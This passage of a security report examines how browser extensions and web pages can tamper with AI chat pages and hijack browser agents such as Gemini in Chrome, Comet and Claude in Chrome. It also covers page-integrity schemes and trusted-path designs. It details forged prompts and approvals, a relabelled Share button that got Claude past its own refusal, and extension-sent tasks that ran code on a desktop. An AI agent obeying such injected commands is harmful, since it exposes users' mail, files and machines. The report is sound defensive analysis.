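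According to Google, the policy does apply to a content script that runs in the page's main world. That could stop the script from contacting an outside server directly. The script can still pass the text through the DOM to another part of the same extension, which can send it out.

A frame on a separate domain is a slightly better obstacle to extensions. An extension with permission only for the assistant's main address can't read the frame, and its maker would have to ask users for access to that domain. However, many extensions have access to all sites, and Chrome lets them run in every frame. An extension could also cover the frame with an imitation.

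### Hidden components and real key presses

Web developers can build part of a page as a closed component, whose contents the page's other scripts can't look up in the DOM. This would keep a simple tracking script from reading the prompt box. But Chrome and Firefox give content scripts a function that opens closed components. A main-world script that runs early enough can also change how the page creates components so that they are never closed.

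A site can also check whether a click or key press came from a person. Each browser event has an isTrusted property, which is true if the user's action caused the event and false if a script created it. If the "Allow" button ignores events marked false, a content script can't approve an action by simulating a click. The check is easy to add and blocks the simplest forgeries, but it would also block tools such as LLM-for-X, which simulated the Enter key at the user's request.

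The check doesn't help when an extension waits for a real key press and adds a sentence to the prompt just as the user presses Enter, because the event is genuine. A script in the main world can also bypass the button by replacing the page's functions or sending its own request to the server. Chromium acknowledges that an extension with the debugger permission may be able to carry out interactions that normally require a person.

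### DOMtegrity

*DOMtegrity* (Toreini, Mehrnezhad and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol for detecting extensions from inside a page. The page is meant to record every change to its own DOM and prove to the server that the record is accurate. The protocol assumes that the user has installed a malicious extension, but that the operating system is clean and the genuine page arrived over HTTPS. It is designed to protect only the page's integrity, so the extension can still read everything.

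The researchers first showed why banks might want this. They wrote an extension that replaced the login boxes on HSBC's website, captured the password and one-time code, and showed the customer a message about technical difficulties while an attacker logged in. Barclays was harder to attack because its customers confirmed each transfer on a separate card reader. The reader prompted for a "REF" number without explaining it, so the extension changed the website's instructions to tell the customer to enter the attacker's account number. Barclays later changed its phone version of the reader to prompt for the payee's account number.

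DOMtegrity works in five steps:

1. The server puts a script at the very start of the page, so that it runs before anything else in the page.
2. The script opens a WebSocket, a two-way connection to the server, and receives a random 256-bit key, *k*. The server gives out one key per session and treats a second request as a sign of an impostor.
3. The script blocks new event handlers and starts recording every element, attribute or piece of text that anything adds, removes or changes.
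4. When the user submits a form, the script combines the recorded changes with the page's final source code into a page identifier, *PID*. It then calculates a tag, *t* = HMAC-SHA-256(*k*, *PID*), which only someone with the key can produce.
5. The server calculates the tag for the page it expected. If the two tags differ, it refuses to continue. If the page can change in ways the server can't predict, the script sends the *PID* as well and the server checks the changes against a set of rules.

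The researchers reran their two attacks on copies of the banks' pages, and the server detected both attacks in Chrome and Firefox. It also detected five other test extensions that each changed a page in a different way. The main drawback was a delay while the script blocked new event handlers, which took 840 milliseconds in Chrome on the copy of the Barclays page. The cryptography took only a few milliseconds.

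### Harmless changes and hostile ones

Toreini and colleagues then loaded a protected page with each of more than 14,000 extensions from the Chrome and Firefox stores. The server rejected the page for 15% of them. The researchers did not check whether any of these extensions were malicious, but note that popular tools such as the grammar checker Grammarly and the password manager LastPass also work by changing the DOM.

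The DOMtegrity paper concludes that the system is compatible with most extensions, which is true of extensions individually. But if a user has 8 extensions, and each has an independent 15% chance of causing a rejection, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. The rate on a real chat site could be higher, because an extension written for ChatGPT would have had no reason to change the researchers' test page. A provider that turned away every user with a modified page would lose many customers.

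The server could use more lenient rules, such as rejecting a page only if its existing text has changed. Almost all the rejections involved added or removed elements, and 86% involved changed attributes, such as an element's colour. Only 2% involved changes to existing text, like the altered instructions in the Barclays attack. That is about 40 extensions out of 14,000, so the more lenient rule would affect few people. However, an extension could easily evade it by removing a paragraph and inserting a new one instead of editing the old one.

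For a chat page, the rule would have to compare the final text of each reply with what the server sent. A translation extension would fail this test because it replaces every word, even though the user wanted the translation. The record describes what changed, but the server can't determine from it whether the user agreed to the change. The prompt box has the same problem, since a sentence added by an extension may look just like one the user typed.

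DOMtegrity was also designed for a form that the user submits once. A chat page keeps adding text and buttons, so blocking new event handlers would break parts of it. The server would check a reply only when the user sent the next prompt, by which time the programmer might already have copied the code. A clipboard swap like the one Ryu and colleagues built can work without changing the DOM, in which case DOMtegrity would not detect it.

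### Whether its assumptions still hold

DOMtegrity relied on browsers preventing extensions from accessing the page's own variables and connections. The table compares its main assumptions with how browsers work in 2026.

| Assumption in 2019 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An extension can't block the page's WebSocket | False. Chrome's webRequest has covered the opening request since version 58, though only extensions installed by an administrator can now use it to block. Ordinary extensions can block the request with declarativeNetRequest rules |
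| An extension can't read messages on the page's WebSocket | True for webRequest, but false for a script that has replaced the page's WebSocket function |
| No script from an extension runs in the page before DOMtegrity | False. Content scripts can run in the main world before any of the page's scripts |
| A script inserted into the page leaves a trace in the DOM | False for main-world content scripts, which don't need a new element in the page |

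The first assumption was out of date when the paper appeared, as Google's *chrome.webRequest* documentation shows, but this matters little. An extension that blocks the connection breaks the page but doesn't fool anyone, because the page can't get its key. The server then receives no valid tag and can refuse service.

The third assumption matters most. Toreini and colleagues argued that a hostile script had to run either too early, before there was a DOM to insert it into, or too late, after DOMtegrity had protected its functions. This no longer holds, because browsers now let an extension place a script directly in the main world. The assumption was probably weak even in 2019, since extensions could already insert a script as a page began to load.

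A script that runs first can replace the function that opens the WebSocket and copy the key when it arrives. It can then calculate a correct tag for an untouched page while showing the user an altered one. The server would receive one key request and a valid tag, as it would from an honest user. In Firefox, an extension could instead remove DOMtegrity before the browser reads the page, then request the key itself.

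### What a page can't prove about itself

Any check in a page can fail the way DOMtegrity did, because code with more power than the check can change what the check observes or replace the result before anyone reads it. The result counts as proof only if it depends on a secret that this code can't read or on an observer that it can't influence.

DOMtegrity uses a secret key and leaves the decision to the server, but the key passes through the page, where a hostile script can take it, and the server's decision rests only on what the page reports. The protocol was sound as long as the browser kept extensions away from the page's variables, which isolated worlds were never meant to guarantee. Toreini and colleagues mention several earlier proposals for stronger limits in the browser, but no mainstream browser had adopted any of them.

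A check that an attacker could evade may still be useful for measuring how common tampering is. The script that measured ad injection on Google's pages in 2014 was no more powerful than DOMtegrity, but it still detected altered pages, presumably because the makers of ad injectors hadn't expected anyone to look. A provider could check AI replies in the same way, but it couldn't use the result to assure a particular user that the page was unaltered.

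### Checks on the provider's server

Some of a provider's defences already rely on a secret or an observer outside the browser, such as the protected conversation history that Kaya and colleagues proposed for chat widgets. With this protection, an extension can still hide an earlier message from the user, but it can't pass off an altered version to the model as the original.

A similar approach works for settings that affect every conversation. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a provider ask for a physical second factor, such as a phone or a USB key, before it changes a user's Custom Instructions. The provider could also email the user whenever the instructions change and display the current ones in the chat window. Many sites already protect passwords this way.

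The chat-window display would help against a stolen login, since the thief doesn't control the victim's screen. It would help less against an extension, which could delete the notice from the DOM. An email is harder to suppress, unless the extension can also read the user's webmail. The second factor is the strongest of the three because it stops the change before it happens. None of them stops an extension from adding the same text to each prompt, since that doesn't change the account's settings.

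Ryu and colleagues also considered having the provider check the model's answers for insecure code, but this would not have caught their clipboard attack, because the insecure code never passed through OpenAI's servers.

### Web Environment Integrity

The server can also get a trustworthy report if something other than the page signs it. In remote attestation, a trusted company or a piece of hardware examines a device and signs a statement about its software. Google proposed this for websites in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer* (Wiser, Benko and colleagues, 2023).

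Under the proposal, a website would ask the browser for a token. The browser would contact an attester, such as Google Play, which would sign a token containing its identity and whether it considered the device trustworthy. The website's server would check the signature. A script in the page couldn't forge the token, because the signing key would never be in the page. According to Google's *Intent to Prototype*, the company wanted to help sites detect bots and other abuse, and planned to start with mobile Chrome and WebView, the component that displays web pages inside Android apps.

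The proposal would have done little to protect a chat from extensions. Interfering with them was explicitly not one of its goals, and the attester would have vouched for the device and its main software, not for what was happening in a page. A genuine copy of Chrome on an unmodified laptop would presumably have passed even with SecondBrain installed and copying every prompt. Even if a site had tied each token to a particular message, an extension could have altered the message before the page requested the token.

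Critics mostly objected to what websites might do with the tokens. EFF's *WEI?* argued that the system would reduce people's control over their own computers and that some websites would probably shut out anyone without an approved browser and operating system. The system would also make it harder to launch a new browser, a risk that Google's own staff had acknowledged. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* argues more broadly that attestation would end the open web. Mozilla and the browser maker Brave also opposed the proposal.

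Google's answer was a "hold-back", in which Chrome would leave out the token in perhaps 5% or 10% of cases, even on approved devices, so that a site that turned away everyone without a token would lose many genuine visitors. This might have kept the web open, but an attacker could have sent no token and passed for one of those visitors. A site could have used the tokens to estimate how much of its traffic was suspicious, but not to decide whether to trust a particular user.

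Google dropped the proposal in November 2023, citing the feedback, and removed the code from Chromium. It turned to a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps, which it said would not come to browsers. Attestation is still used elsewhere. WinBuzzer's *Google Yields to Community Pressure, Shelves Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) notes that Apple already had a scheme in Safari, which had caused less controversy because fewer people use that browser. Google also had two attestation services, Play Integrity and Firebase App Check. An AI company can use such services to check that requests come from a genuine copy of its phone app.

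### Public records of a page's code

The browser can also verify the site. Normally a website can send different code to each visitor without anyone else knowing. Someone who hacked an assistant's servers could send a chat-stealing script to one journalist and the normal page to everyone else. *WAIT* (Meißner, Kargl and Erb, 2021) proposes public records of web application code to make this kind of attack detectable.

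*WhatsApp Code Verify* (2022) describes a working system that Meta built for WhatsApp's website. Meta calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the site's code and gives it to Cloudflare, a separate company that runs web infrastructure. A browser extension called Code Verify hashes the code the user received and compares the result with Cloudflare's copy. Its icon turns green if they match and red if there may be a security problem. Meta extended the system to Messenger in 2022 and to Instagram in 2023. Few people seem to use it, at least in Firefox, where Meta's *Code Verify* listing showed 733 users in July 2026.

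Code Verify's icon turns orange if the page needs reloading or another extension is interfering, and Code Verify then recommends pausing other extensions. Few other tools warn users about extensions. But Code Verify is an extension too, so it has no more power than the ones it warns about. It checks the page's own scripts and style sheets, which would not normally include another extension's content script, so an extension could rewrite a message while the icon stayed green.

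Cloudflare, Mozilla, Meta and the Freedom of the Press Foundation are developing a version for all websites, called Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, which Rosenberg wrote for Cloudflare, explains the design. A site publishes a manifest listing the hash of every file it uses, and the browser can refuse to run any script the manifest doesn't cover. The manifest's hash identifies that version of the whole site.

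Each version of the site goes into a public log built as a hash chain. If *m*ₙ is the hash of the *n*th version's manifest, the chain starts with *c*₁ = H(*m*₁) and continues with *c*ₙ = H(*c*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ). Changing an old entry would change every later value, so nobody can quietly rewrite the history. Independent organisations, called witnesses, check that each new version of the log only adds to the previous one and then sign it. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the witnesses' signatures and a proof that the manifest is in the log.

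An attacker who took over a site might first try to withdraw the site from the system. Rosenberg suggests that browsers carry a list of participating sites and refuse a withdrawal until it is, for example, 24 hours old. The witnesses' signatures might expire after about a week, so that a site couldn't keep serving old versions with known flaws.

WAICT could be useful to AI providers. Rosenberg mentions confidential language models, which use cryptography in the browser to assure users that their conversations stay private. This assurance is worth little if the provider can secretly change the code. The log might also help someone auditing third-party scripts, since it would record the code that each participating site had used. The log does not determine whether code is malicious, so somebody still has to read the code.

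Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced a prototype of WAICT in Firefox Nightly, the browser's test version. Mozilla describes the prototype as unfinished, and users have to switch it on. WAICT avoids the main objection to Web Environment Integrity because it gives the site no information about the user's device and no new reason to turn anyone away.

It also doesn't stop extensions from altering the page. Mozilla designed it to protect against a malicious server, and Rosenberg writes that users have to trust the browser that performs the checks. A content script that edits a reply in the DOM doesn't change any file in the manifest, so the browser would still accept the page as genuine.

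## Moving the assistant into the browser's own interface

An extension can rewrite a reply even on a page whose code the browser has verified, because the reply is in the DOM. One way around this is to move the conversation out of the web page. Google shows its Gemini assistant in a side panel, which is part of Chrome's own frame next to the page, and Microsoft does the same with Copilot in Edge. Perplexity and Opera have built whole browsers, Comet and Opera Neon, around an assistant. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, also known as Claude for Chrome, is an extension with its own side panel. Most of these assistants are also browser agents.

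A side panel looks safer than a web page because browsers let extensions change web pages, but not the browser's own components or other extensions, as Unit 42 explains in its report on Chrome's Gemini panel. A content script that rewrites answers on chatgpt.com can't reach the text in such a panel. When LayerX took control of Claude in Chrome in 2026, its researchers could give Claude orders but couldn't see the panel, so they had to work out what Claude had done from its effects, such as a sent email.

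Researchers have nevertheless got past this protection in all five products. They did so through the web page that gives the assistant its orders.

### The body and the page

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) uses research by the company Forever Security to describe the design that the five products share. The assistant has a "body" in the browser, which can see the screen and take actions, and in some products can also open files or use the camera. Its "brain" runs on the vendor's servers and decides what the body should do. The body accepts commands only from a single page on the vendor's website, which is gemini.google.com in Chrome and perplexity.ai in Comet.

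This arrangement is convenient for the company, presumably because it can change a web page at any time without releasing a new version of the browser. But it means the most powerful part of the assistant takes instructions from a web page, the least powerful part of the browser. An extension that can't modify the powerful part can still change the page, and the powerful part then carries out the extension's instructions as if they came from Google or Perplexity. LayerX calls this a confused deputy, the security term for a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party.

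How much an attacker gains depends on what the extension could already do. An extension with access to every site can read the user's email without any help from an assistant, while one with access only to claude.ai has to get Claude to open the mailbox. An ordinary extension also can't switch on the camera without the browser asking the user, so controlling a panel that can do so gives the attacker a new ability.

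### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Chrome's Gemini panel displays the same web application as gemini.google.com. An extension with the right permissions can change this application in an ordinary tab. Neither Google nor Unit 42 considers that a flaw, because the application has no special powers there. In the panel, Chrome also connects the application to functions that read local files, take screenshots and use the camera and microphone.

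Unit 42 found that the network rules that ad blockers and other Manifest V3 extensions can use also affected the copy in the panel. An extension could use them to run its own code there, with the panel's powers. In the demonstration, the extension started the camera and microphone without asking for consent, opened local files and folders, and took screenshots of tabs showing any site that used HTTPS. The user only had to click the button that opens Gemini.

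The extension could also make the panel show a fake page that asks for private information. Unit 42 considers this especially dangerous because the panel is part of the browser and people have reason to trust it.

Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026, in Chrome version 143.0.7499.192. The public catalogue lists the flaw as CVE-2026-0628, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, scored its severity at 8.8 out of 10.

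Google had not treated LayerX's 2025 attack on the Gemini assistant inside Gmail as a software vulnerability. The two decisions are consistent, because the panel was part of the browser, while the assistant in Gmail was part of a web page, which Google expects extensions to change. Gemini appears at the side of the window in both cases, so users have no obvious way to tell that Google protects only the panel from extensions.

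### BragJack

Gal Weizman, the researcher who had publicly described the Gemini flaw in March 2026, then looked for the same weakness in other products. His company, Forever Security, published the results in September under the name BragJack. The attacking extension used two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to use declarativeNetRequest, to put its own code into the trusted page. Many ad blockers have both permissions, so an administrator couldn't identify the attacking extension by its permissions.

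The table lists what the extension could do in each product and what each company paid Forever Security for reporting the flaw.

| Product | What the extension could do | CVE entry and fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, read the browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, read the browser profile and history | No CVE | $7,000 |
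| Copilot in Edge | Control the agent | CVE-2026-55945, fixed on 2 July 2026 in version 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | No CVE | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | No CVE | $600 |

All of these were demonstrations, and The Hacker News mentions no real-world attacks. Each required the attacker's extension to be running already in the victim's browser. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account. Without a CVE entry, an administrator has no public record of which version fixed the flaw and would have to ask the company.

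The published account is unclear about how much the user has to do. It says that the extension reached the assistant with a single click, but its list of capabilities says that no clicks were necessary. Unit 42's description makes clear that in Chrome the user had to open the panel.

Controlling the agent may be as serious as reading files, because the agent works in the user's own accounts. SquareX's *Architectural Security Vulnerabilities of AI Browsers* notes that such agents typically have the same privileges as the user. In one of its case studies, Comet approved a fraudulent access request, which gave an outsider access to the victim's business email. The Edge flaw's severity score of 4.2 probably understates the danger for an employee whose browser is logged in to the payroll system.

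### Three flaws in Claude in Chrome

Anthropic's extension is the best-documented example because three security companies examined it in turn, and LayerX and Manifold Security each got past one of Anthropic's fixes. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* reports that the extension has over 3 million users. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the agent is logged in wherever the user is logged in, and the user can't switch this off.

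| Published | Researchers | What the extension failed to check | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Koi | Which claude.ai address a command came from | Commands had to come from the main address (January 2026) |
| May 2026 | LayerX | Which script on claude.ai sent the command | Approval prompts in the side panel (version 1.0.70, 6 May), then a fixed list of tasks |
| July 2026 | Manifold Security | Whether a person had clicked the button | Nothing by 14 July |

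The flaw Koi found could be exploited without a hostile extension. For its introductory tour, Anthropic's extension could receive a prompt from a web page and pass it to Claude as though the user had written it. The extension accepted these prompts from any address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA, a test to tell people from bots, made by another company, Arkose Labs. Koi found an old version of the CAPTCHA there with a cross-site scripting flaw.

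Any website could load that old version invisibly and use it to send Claude a prompt. The victim only had to visit the site. Koi used this to steal a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. The fixed extension, released on 15 January, accepted messages only from the exact origin https://claude.ai, and Koi found that its attack no longer worked. Anthropic closed the report, then reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still exposed. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on 19 February. Koi advises users to check that they have at least version 1.0.41.

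Anthropic quickly made the fix Koi had asked for. But the extension still trusted messages based on the site they came from, and other extensions can run scripts on that site.

### Commands and approvals through the same door

LayerX built an extension that declared a content script for claude.ai and almost nothing else. The script ran in the page's main world, so Claude's extension treated its messages as coming from claude.ai. LayerX describes its extension as having no permissions but, as with its 2025 tests, that description omits the site access that a content script implies.

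The researchers had Claude open a Google Drive file named "Top Secret" and share it with an outsider, send an email, and copy code from a private GitHub repository. They also had it summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

One of Claude's two defences against this was to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, such as sending an email. LayerX's script answered "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude went ahead, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. Anyone who could send a prompt could also send the approval, because both travelled the same way. A generic "yes" was enough because Claude didn't tie it to a particular action.

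Claude also refused some requests outright, such as sharing an organisation's Google Drive files with outsiders. LayerX got round this by changing the page Claude was looking at. It removed words such as "private" and relabelled the "Share" button "Request feedback", then told Claude to click "Request feedback". An extension would presumably need access to the Drive page as well as to claude.ai to do this.

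The trick works because another extension can edit the page that a browser agent reads. Zenity Labs explains that Claude can read a page as an annotated version of the DOM, as plain text or as a screenshot. The edit changes all three. The DOM is therefore part of the channel in two ways, since the user reads replies from it in an ordinary chat and a browser agent also reads web pages from it. In CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*, Ax Sharma of Manifold Security says this manipulation is more sophisticated than the forged prompts and shows that monitoring an agent's prompts isn't enough.

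LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that received the messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70 kept that part and added approval prompts in the side panel. LayerX's extension couldn't press the buttons on those prompts, which was an improvement for users in the default mode, "Ask before acting".

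LayerX found two ways around the fix. The new prompts did not appear in a Claude in Chrome mode called "Act without asking", and LayerX could detect when a user had switched it on. The researchers could also open a second side panel that behaved as if this mode were on, even if the user had chosen the default. LayerX has a commercial interest in alarming findings, but it describes both methods in enough detail for Anthropic to check them. Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment.

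### The forged click

Anthropic then limited web pages to starting nine tasks, whose wording was fixed in the extension, according to The Hacker News (2026), which reported on Manifold Security's work. A hostile script could therefore no longer write its own prompts. Three of the tasks are practice for new users, three work with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

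Such a script could still start one of the nine tasks. Claude's extension waits for a click on a particular button on claude.ai and opens the side panel with the matching task. It did not check the browser's isTrusted property, which would have distinguished a person's click from a simulated one. Any extension able to run a script on claude.ai could therefore add the button and simulate a click on it.

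In the default mode, the user had to approve the task in the side panel before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran without an approval prompt. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* (2026) describes a task that goes beyond reading: it finds promotional emails in the user's inbox and clicks their unsubscribe links.

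Manifold also found that the side panel could start with all permission checks off if its internal address contained a certain setting. A red banner warned the user only after the session had started. Manifold found no way for an outsider to set this address, so the flaw was dangerous only in combination with some future bug. LayerX had described outsiders opening such a session in version 1.0.70, and Manifold first tested 1.0.72, so Anthropic may have blocked outsiders from doing this between those versions but left the setting in place.

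Manifold reported both problems on 21 May, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day before closing both reports. It gave different reasons:

- Anthropic was already tracking the forged click under LayerX's earlier finding, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix".
- It considered the address setting harmless because only the extension itself used it, for tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended.

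Anthropic marked its internal report of the earlier finding as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July, Manifold checked version 1.0.80 and found the affected code unchanged, byte for byte. The Hacker News unpacked the same version, examined all 90 of its script files and confirmed both flaws. As of 14 July, there was no patch, CVE entry or public response from Anthropic.

Sharma thinks one extra line of code would make the extension reject simulated clicks. That line would be worth adding, but it would not establish who is making the request. Another extension that controls the page can put the button where the user is about to click, and the click would then be genuine. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) makes a similar point about the list of nine tasks, which changed what others could request without changing who could make requests.

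In the meantime, Malwarebytes recommends that users turn off "Act without asking" and remove any extension they don't fully trust. It suggests disabling Claude for Chrome on computers with sensitive mail or business accounts.

Claude in Chrome was still in beta in July. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announces its full release and credits better safeguards against indirect prompt injection. Those safeguards address a different problem from forged commands, which Forever Security's extension also managed to send in its BragJack tests. The July findings don't show how the current version behaves, so anyone who depends on it should test it.

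### From a website to another computer

The same trust can extend beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November 2026 that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could also send these tasks. An extension that controlled claude.ai could therefore send tasks to the desktop agent.

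In Weizman's test, the extension sent four prompts and pressed the "Allow" buttons, which were part of the web page. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, so one of the prompts, written as if by the user, reassured it. Claude then installed the package, which opened the Calculator program to prove that outside code had run.

The desktop agent didn't have to be on the same computer as the extension. If an employee uses a personal Claude account on a work laptop, a hostile extension in their home browser could run code on the laptop. The company's extension policy would not prevent this, because the company doesn't manage the home computer.

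Weizman sent his report to Anthropic on 14 May, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. It decided to retire Dispatch, with a target of the end of October, and Weizman described the retirement as still under way when he published. He argues that retiring one feature doesn't solve the problem, because Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. In his view, a logged-in session doesn't prove that the user authorised a command.

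### Imitation side panels

An attacker who can persuade the user to use a fake panel doesn't need to control the real one. An extension that can change a page can draw a strip along the page's right-hand edge with the assistant's logo, colours and prompt box. SquareX demonstrated fake AI sidebars of this kind in 2025.

A web page can imitate an assistant's side panel without breaking any of the browser's boundaries, because the imitation is part of the page's own DOM. Chromium's developers say that only the strip at the top of the window is safe from imitation by a page, and a side panel starts below that strip.

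The imitation has none of the real panel's powers over files, the camera or other tabs, but it gives its maker complete control over the conversation. The maker can read every prompt and either write every reply or pass the questions to a genuine model and change only the answers that matter. A user who asks how to install a program could receive a command that installs something else. Prompt integrity and reply integrity both fail, and the assistant's real provider may never receive a message.

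A user can check for an imitation panel by looking at the account's chat history on another device. The conversation should be missing if the panel is fake, unless the extension forwards it under the user's login. The user can also open the browser's settings page, which extensions generally can't change, and see whether the panel still works there. This second test would not expose an extension that opens a real side panel of its own under a misleading name, which Chrome allows. To find that kind, the user has to look at the list of installed extensions.

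### Checking the sender

These cases suggest some rules for building a trustworthy panel. The most important is that the part of the assistant that carries out commands should verify what sent them, and the name of a website isn't enough. Chrome identifies the site a message came from, but not the script on that site that sent it, so Claude in Chrome couldn't distinguish messages sent by Anthropic's own code from those sent by LayerX's script.

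LayerX recommends that Anthropic accept messages only from a list of trusted extensions. This is sound because the browser itself supplies the sending extension's identifier, and a web page can't impersonate an extension. The change would be a modest inconvenience, since Anthropic would have to move the button that starts tasks from its website to the side panel.

LayerX's other suggestion is for the page to sign its requests, for example with a secret token. That would probably fail as the DOMtegrity protocol did, since a hostile script that starts before the page's own code can copy the token or have the page sign a false request. Restricting what outsiders can ask for is a useful second defence, and Anthropic's list of nine tasks did limit the damage. The remaining harm depends on what is on the list, and Anthropic could have left out Gmail.

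### Keeping extensions out of the trusted page

If a web page must control the part of the assistant that acts in the browser, other extensions should not be able to change that page. A browser maker can ensure this for its own panel by blocking extensions' scripts and network rules from affecting anything the panel loads. A company that makes only an extension can't protect its website this way. It could instead include the page in the extension, where other extensions can't run scripts, but then every change to the page would require a new release.

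Administrators can do part of this themselves with the Chrome and Edge policy that blocks extensions on chosen sites. The policy can cover claude.ai, gemini.google.com and perplexity.ai, even if employees use only the side panel. Claude's own extension would need an exemption because it runs a script on claude.ai. An individual can get a similar result by using a browser profile with Claude in Chrome as its only extension.

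Neither measure would have stopped every attack described here. Koi's attack could come from any website, and Weizman's could start on a computer the administrator had never seen.

### Where to ask for approval

Approval prompts belong in the browser's own interface, where a page's scripts can't press the buttons. Experience with Anthropic's products supports this fairly directly. Weizman's extension pressed "Allow" on a web page, and LayerX's sent "yes" as a chat message. After Anthropic moved the approval into the side panel, LayerX could no longer give approval itself and had to look for a way to avoid the prompt.

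An imitation panel doesn't defeat this rule, because clicking its fake "Allow" button doesn't press the real one. An attacker could still use the panel to tell the user to approve the genuine prompt when it appears.

Only the user should be able to turn the prompts off. Manifold recommends that the side panel always start in the mode that asks, whatever its address contains. LayerX recommends tying each approval to one action and accepting it only once, so that a repeated "yes" has no effect.

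A permission prompt in the assistant's genuine panel can still mislead if it takes its wording from the page. LayerX renamed a "Share" button "Request feedback". If Claude had then asked for permission to click "Request feedback", the user would have had little reason to refuse. To be reliable, the prompt would have to state the action's effect, such as sharing a named file with a named person, and get those details from a source the page can't edit. An assistant that only reads labels and screenshots can't supply them, which is one reason to confirm the most serious actions on a second device.

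## Building an approval step that other code cannot forge

Confirming an action on a second device only helps if the device shows the user what the server will do and the server can verify that the user approved that exact action. Security engineers worked on both problems long before AI assistants existed, first for military computers and later for sign-in screens, browsers and banks. The banks' systems are the closest to what a browser agent needs.

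### Trusted paths in operating systems

The term "trusted path" comes from the US *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. In the Orange Book, the path connects a person at a terminal to the trusted computing base, which is the hardware and software that enforce the computer's security rules. Only the person or the base can open the path.

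The Orange Book sorts computers into classes, from D (minimal protection) up to A1, and requires a trusted path only from B2 up. In B2, the path has to cover signing in, and only the user can start it. In B3, it has to be available whenever the user needs to be certain of reaching the trusted base, for example to change a security level, and it must be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths". An agent's request to send money is more like the B3 case, because it comes long after the user has signed in.

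The best-known trusted path is Ctrl+Alt+Delete in Windows. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* describes the attack it prevents, in which a hostile program displays a copy of the Windows sign-in box and records the password. According to Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon*, the sign-in component registers the key combination as it starts, before any other program can claim it. When someone presses the keys, Windows switches to a separate desktop that holds the real sign-in box, which would take the user away from a fake one.

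Requiring Ctrl+Alt+Delete protects users only if they are in the habit of pressing it. A fake box that doesn't mention the keys can still fool someone who forgets. Administrators can also switch off the requirement, which some people with physical impairments find difficult. The keys connect the user to Windows, which has no record of what an assistant on a website is proposing to do, and a website can't use them to ask for approval.

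### Two designs for browsers

In 2005, two groups of researchers proposed trusted paths for browsers. Both were trying to stop fake websites from stealing passwords.

In *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, Ye, Smith and Anthony first showed how bad the problem was by building a test site that opened a window with all the browser's bars turned off and filled it with pictures of those bars. The imitation had working buttons, a false address, a padlock and a false security certificate. The user appeared to be visiting a secure site, but the whole window was one web page that the attacker controlled.

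Their remedy was to put a thick coloured border around every window, orange for the browser's own messages and blue for anything from a website. Because a page can draw an orange border too, the borders also switched at random between a raised and a sunken look, all at about the same time and in step with a small reference window. A website couldn't see the random number that controlled the changes, so a forged border would soon fall out of step. The browser chose a new value every half second, so a forger had a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of matching the borders for five seconds.

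The user had to watch the borders and know what they meant. In a test with 37 students, 89% correctly identified a genuine window and 89% a false one when the reference window was visible. The students had just heard an explanation and were looking for forgeries. Only a quarter said they always checked a browser's security features before sending private information.

Rachna Dhamija and Doug Tygar proposed Dynamic Security Skins. Their browser extension had a trusted window where the user entered a username and a single password. Behind it appeared a photograph the user had chosen, which a fake window wouldn't have. To identify the website, the browser and the server each calculated the same abstract pattern, a "skin", during the login. According to Galexia's 2007 review of online authentication, the user then only had to check that the skin in the trusted window matched the one on the web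 page.

A reader who commented on Schneier's *Security Skins* (2005), a blog post about the idea, doubted that anyone could make a trusted window reliable inside a browser, noting that browsers were built to keep web content from reaching the operating system and had little protection in the other direction. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They assume that the attacker reaches the user's computer only through web pages, so a hostile program on the computer could read the random number and defeat the borders.

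The moving borders might still help against the imitation side panels that SquareX demonstrated, because an extension that draws a fake panel in the page couldn't see the random number. No major browser has adopted them. They also wouldn't reveal that an extension had altered a reply on a genuine page, because the whole page would have the same blue border.

### How banks took the transaction off the computer

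Man-in-the-browser attacks forced banks to assume that the customer's computer was already compromised. *Concepts against Man-in-the-Browser Attacks* (Gühring, 2006) describes such an attack. The hostile code, often a browser extension, waited until the customer had logged in and submitted a transfer. It then replaced the details with its own, and when the bank returned a receipt, it put the original details back.

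Gühring lists passwords, one-time codes, smart cards and fingerprints among the login methods that failed, because the attack came after the customer had logged in correctly. A one-time code for each transfer also failed if it was only a number, because the extension attached the code the customer typed for one payment to another.

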